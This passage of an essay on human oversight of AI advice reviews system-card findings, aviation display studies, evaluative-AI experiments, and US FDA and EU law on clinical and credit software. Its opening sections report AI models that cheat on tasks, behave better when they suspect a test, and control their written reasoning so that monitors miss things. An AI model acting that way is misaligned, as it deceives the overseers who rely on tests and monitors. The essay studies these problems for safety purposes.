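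Other publications state such findings more firmly. The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 cites interpretability analyses as evidence that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in an earlier model in arguing that such models are becoming harder to control.

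### A suspected cause put to the test

Whether models recognise tests matters for every other result in a system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from the company's alignment assessment that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It lists one limitation as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

An AI judge decided that internal evidence of test awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The judge's score shows that a connection looked plausible, but not what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

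Another blogger, peralice (2026), tested the effect directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). This suggests that the newer model's good results in an obvious test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

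The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line might also have worked as a reminder to behave. Adding a reminder that does not mention testing would help separate the two explanations.

### Should an internal finding settle a safety question?

The best argument for relying on internal evidence is that behavioural tests and written reasoning are becoming less reliable. A model can behave well just because it recognises a test, and if it can control its written reasoning, it can leave out what a monitor is looking for. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling that reasoning. Activations are harder to disguise, at least for now, and reading them does not depend on the model's honesty.

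The auditor usually reads a description of the activations written by another trained model. Like any written rationale, the description can be fluent but wrong about what the activations mean. When Claude also investigates the transcripts and groups the findings, several steps of the audit may miss the same problems. Finding no problems is especially weak evidence of safety, because a tool can miss a behaviour entirely. The tools for reading internals, for example, missed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

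A worrying finding can reasonably justify delaying a release while researchers investigate, since a false alarm would only lose them time. A reassuring finding needs stronger support, because if it is wrong, the model will be released with an undetected fault. In either case, researchers can test what the description implies. For the browser game, they could let the model run code and report real results. If the descriptions still included fabrication, they would depend on something other than whether the model had made up its report.

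## Which designs and legal rules keep the decision with the expert?

Aviation researchers compared ways to advise an expert long before language models existed. When ice builds up on an aircraft, a status display shows where the ice is and leaves the response to the pilot, while a command display shows the pilot what to do. The location matters because a pilot lowers the nose to recover from a stalled wing but raises the nose to recover from a stalled tailplane.

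In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested status and command displays with 27 commercial pilots in a flight simulator. Nine pilots had a status display, nine a command display and nine neither. Each flew 20 landing approaches, most of them with ice, and the displays were right 70% of the time. Pilots with either display did better than those without one when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong. The drop in performance from wrong displays was particularly large with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing.

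Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe the wider research project, give stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots without a display stalled 30% of the time. Those with a display stalled 18% of the time when it was right and 89% when it was wrong. At those rates, a display that was right 70% of the time would raise the overall stall rate to about 39%. A display would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the 30% stall rate of pilots without one.

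A status display therefore doesn't guarantee that pilots will check for themselves. A pilot can accept a false report of ice on the wing just as a dermatologist can accept a misleading heat map. But the pilot still must work out a response, which probably gives her another chance to notice that the report doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where an immediate response may be worth the risk of a wrong one.

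### Evidence without a recommendation

A diagnosis on a screen works more as an instruction than as information, even with an explanation beside it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that the usual explanation gives only the evidence for the model's answer and against the alternatives. A doctor who favours another diagnosis learns why the model rejected it, but not what supports it. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would give evidence for and against whichever diagnosis the doctor is considering and usually make no recommendation.

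The proposal draws on research showing that experts tend to think of a few likely answers quickly and then look for evidence about each. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

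Miller illustrates the design with a skin lesion on a patient's back. The screen lists seven possible diagnoses, with the three most likely in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads) and actinic keratosis. The dermatologist suspects basal cell carcinoma and selects it. The tool then lists the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. She might then select melanoma to see whether it explains those last three findings better, and recheck the lesion's outline before deciding.

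The bold type is still advice. If the model misses the correct diagnosis, the dermatologist can select it anyway, but the screen gives her less reason to.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions. It measures how strongly each finding counts for or against a diagnosis with a quantity called the weight of evidence, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define as

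weight of evidence = log [P(finding given this diagnosis) / P(finding given any other diagnosis)]

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 60% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions are asymmetric, while 10% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions bleed. Asymmetry then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, and bleeding has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.7. If the two findings are independent, their weights add up to 0.4, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by 1.5 and raises a 20% chance to 27%. A clinician who thinks the model has been misled by something irrelevant, such as dense hair over the lesion, can ignore that item and keep the rest.

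### Does withholding the recommendation improve decisions?

Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it, while another saw no answer, only the evidence for and against all three prices.

When the model was wrong, 74% of the first group's judgements matched its answer, compared with 53% of the second group's. The second group also departed from the model's answer more often when the model was right (24% of the time, compared with 18%). Both groups took about 18 minutes. The second group's estimates were slightly better on average, with a Brier score of 0.27 compared with 0.29. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes, and lower scores are better.

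The benefit depended on how often the model was wrong. At the rates in this experiment, withholding the recommendation would lead to more mistakes overall once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This estimate favors withholding, because it assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then chose the right price, even with three prices to choose from.

The experiment also had no group working without help, so some of the second group's matching mistakes may have come from misleading houses rather than the model. But the evidence could certainly mislead people. In a follow-up, all the evidence for one expensive house favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

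A second test was less favourable. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The help came from a simple statistical model. Two of the groups saw arguments for a high income paired with arguments against. The evaluative AI group had to click a button to see each side.

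| What participants saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| The model's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Both sides of the evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| The estimate and both sides of the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Both sides of the evidence, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

People with any form of evidence spent 10 to 16 seconds longer on each estimate, a difference that could not be due to chance. Their estimates were not measurably better, since the differences in the Brier score could be due to chance (p = 0.154).

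Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without help mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics of the person in the case, such as age or education, while the evaluative AI group mentioned 1.6. The tool was meant to help people examine a case but seems to have led them to examine less of it, although they may simply have written about the tool instead.

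Kornowicz's model was right in 15 of 20 cases, close to the accuracy at which the advantage in the house price experiment would disappear. This may partly explain the different results, though the tasks also differed in other ways. For instance, the house price group did not have to ask for the evidence.

### A change in how much evidence people require

Two people can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish true from false from how much evidence they require before saying "true". If H is the share of true cases a person accepts, F is the share of false cases she accepts, and Z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, then

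sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Suppose one analyst accepts 84% of true matches and 50% of false ones, and another accepts 50% of true matches and 16% of false ones. Both have a sensitivity of 1, and both are right 67% of the time if half of the matches are true. But the first has a threshold of −0.5 and the second +0.5. If accepted matches lead to arrests, the first analyst will accuse many more innocent people.

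Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. A simulated AI system was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation required less evidence than people with no AI. Their evidence threshold was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. The effect remained when people could explore alternative interpretations but also saw a recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people with no AI.

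This is evidence that a recommendation can affect a decision without changing how often people are right. The change was not necessarily for the worse, because people without AI started with a very cautious threshold, around 1.2, and a lower one may have corrected a tendency to miss real themes. Whether that is good depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

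### Trauma doctors with and without a recommendation

These experiments tested members of the public, whereas Miller intended evaluative AI for experts who make important decisions fairly rarely. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested a related design with 35 clinicians who treat badly injured patients. For each of 12 simulated children, the clinicians decided under time pressure whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI. In others, a screen organised the important findings as they came in. In the rest, the screen also showed a recommendation at the end, which was right three times out of four.

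The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the findings and a recommendation as with no AI. They were 1.26 times as high with the findings alone, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of support could also be due to chance (p = 0.15), so the experiment does not show that the recommendation caused the improvement.

The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. Answers that clinicians chose before the recommendation appeared, and did not change, were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for answers chosen at the same stage in cases with no recommendation to come. The recommendation can explain only a little of this gap, by prompting some clinicians to abandon wrong answers. It did seem to do more good than harm when it changed someone's mind. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after a correct recommendation,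 and a right answer to a wrong one twice after an incorrect recommendation.

Neither kind of support slowed the clinicians down. Most had decided before the recommendation arrived, so they used it as a second opinion. An emergency physician wrote that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when it was wrong "because it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found such conflicts "discomfiting". Twelve clinicians ignored the recommendations altogether.

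### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can also try to produce this pause deliberately, which is called cognitive forcing. Le and colleagues list four versions. In the first three, a person must give her own answer before seeing the model's, wait 30 seconds for the model's answer, or ask for it. The fourth shows the explanation but never the answer. Zewe reports a suggestion that users commit to a diagnosis before the AI offers one, since people who see its output first tend to defer to it more.

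Miller reports that in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, the first three versions slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall performance. People also liked these versions least. Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. When the recommendation arrives, the explanation still concerns the model's preferred answer and gives little information about the one the person had in mind.

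Showing an explanation without the answer has had mixed results. Gajos and Mamykina found that it helped people make better decisions about nutrition and learn more from them. But in the house price experiment, when the model's answer was right, people who saw only the evidence behind it chose a different answer 41% of the time, more than twice as often as people who saw the answer. Le and colleagues think the evidence-only group had trouble working out which answer the evidence supported.

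Experts who decide first may gain less from a good model. Le and colleagues cite two studies in which radiologists who had already read an X-ray tended not to use the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. Delaying the advice is also harder to justify in an emergency. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation first.

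Clinicians may also resist the extra work. Mastrianni and colleagues mention ophthalmologists who disliked measures to reduce bias, such as having to justify certain decisions, because these added steps to their job. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines efficiency alongside ophthalmologists' diagnostic accuracy. *Engaging with AI* (2025) warns that asking users questions can make them overthink and reject good advice. In the same work, displaying the model's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and resist it when it was wrong.

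No design has done best everywhere, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that what works depends on the task. A pause seems most worthwhile when the model is often wrong, the expert can check it, and the delay won't harm anyone. The only positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review came from designs that slowed clinicians down.

### When US law treats software as an adviser

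In the United States, whether a clinician can check a recommendation affects whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software that made it. Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) exempts some clinical software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
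- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

The last condition resembles the distinction between settling a decision and directing attention. In its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, the FDA advises developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how they validated it. The FDA also advises them to show the clinician relevant gaps on the screen, such as missing test results.

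The guidance treats urgent decisions differently because a clinician may have no time to review anything. For example, software that warns of an imminent stroke is still regulated as a device. Bragg and colleagues thought commands were most useful in emergencies, which are also the cases where the FDA's approach doesn't let a developer avoid regulation by promising that the clinician will check.

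The FDA has become less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. Its 2022 guidance treated a list of options as support for a decision, but one specific diagnosis or treatment as closer to a directive. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when only one option is reasonable, but the developer has to judge that in advance, and the clinician loses a prompt to consider alternatives.

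The dermatologist's heat map could not qualify for the exemption, even if it was easy to check, because the model analyses an image. A language model that reads a patient's notes and writes a rationale for a prescription might qualify. But written rationales misled people more than heat maps did in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Kayser and colleagues.

### Does anyone review the basis?

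The US exemption depends on what the software enables a clinician to do and what its developer intends. It does not require evidence that clinicians review the basis of a recommendation or notice mistakes when they do.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that people often skip the explanations they are shown. Their 283 online participants predicted whether university students would drop out. They first gave an initial answer, then saw an AI suggestion, usually with an explanation, and gave a final answer. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on this second step. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who were shown that explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

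Participants may have had good reason to skim. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. They generally spent about half as long on the second step when the AI agreed with them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% over the two steps, almost matching the AI's 73%, and people who took longer did no better. A doctor has more at stake than an online participant paid a few pounds, but she also has less time and sees far more recommendations.

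A doctor who agrees with the software may end her review there. If both have made the same mistake, an explanation she could have checked will not help her, because she has no reason to open it. A developer could fully meet the legal condition and still sell a tool whose explanations few people read.

### Software that directs attention to part of an image

The FDA has a separate category for software that directs attention. Under section 892.2070 of its regulations, a medical image analyser is meant to mark, highlight or otherwise "direct the clinicians' attention to portions of a radiology image" that may be abnormal. It might circle a possible nodule on a chest X-ray. The category excludes software intended to replace the radiologist's own reading, decide which patients a radiologist sees first, or recommend a diagnosis. Software for the last two purposes belongs in other categories.

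These products are medical devices, so each developer must submit evidence that its device improves readers' performance when used as instructed. That is a better test than asking whether clinicians can review the basis for the device's output, because it measures what they do with the marks, and a radiologist who ignored the marks would not improve.

An average gain could still hide worse performance where the software is wrong, for example if readers look less carefully at the unmarked parts of an image. To rule this out, the developer would have to report performance separately for abnormalities that the software missed and normal areas that it marked. The software's category shows how its developer intends radiologists to use it, but only a study that reports these results separately can show whether they use it that way.

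### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

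Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the online retailer's fraud analysts would probably not benefit from Article 14.

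The power to overrule a system matters. In Allegheny County, workers who could see a family's records often investigated even when a faulty score was too low. Most of Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, but the experiments on over-reliance give little reason to think this is enough, because participants accepted wrong answers from the model that they were free to reject.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment did not realise that text alone was misleading them. A general warning about over-reliance would not have helped them identify which of the model's suggestions to doubt.

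One part of Article 14 does require a check when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a surveillance camera. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Two people may still make the same mistake if both have seen the system's match first, so it would help to have one of them compare the face with those of several similar candidates without knowing which one the system chose.

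### Scores that others draw on strongly

The Court of Justice of the European Union has taken into account how a score is actually used. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about them. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details, including the weight of each piece of information, as a trade secret.

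Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it had made no decision because the lender chose whether to grant the loan. In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

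The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score worked, or from SCHUFA, which had not made the decision. Adding a person at the end does not avoid Article 22 if that person nearly always follows the score.

On this approach, the same score could fall under Article 22 at one organisation and not at another. The Colorado child protection teams investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see the scores, so a court would have trouble finding that the teams drew strongly on the scores. It would easily find that a lender with a fixed cut-off did.

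The Court did not say how much reliance is too much, and how often an expert agrees with a model does not always show whether she relies on it too much. One clinician in the Oxford ultrasound study agreed with the model almost every time, apparently because its explanations led her to trust it. But a clinician who examined every image thoroughly could agree with a very accurate model just as often. The difference would show in cases where the model is wrong and evidence of the error is available. An organisation could include some of these cases in a training exercise to see who catches the errors.
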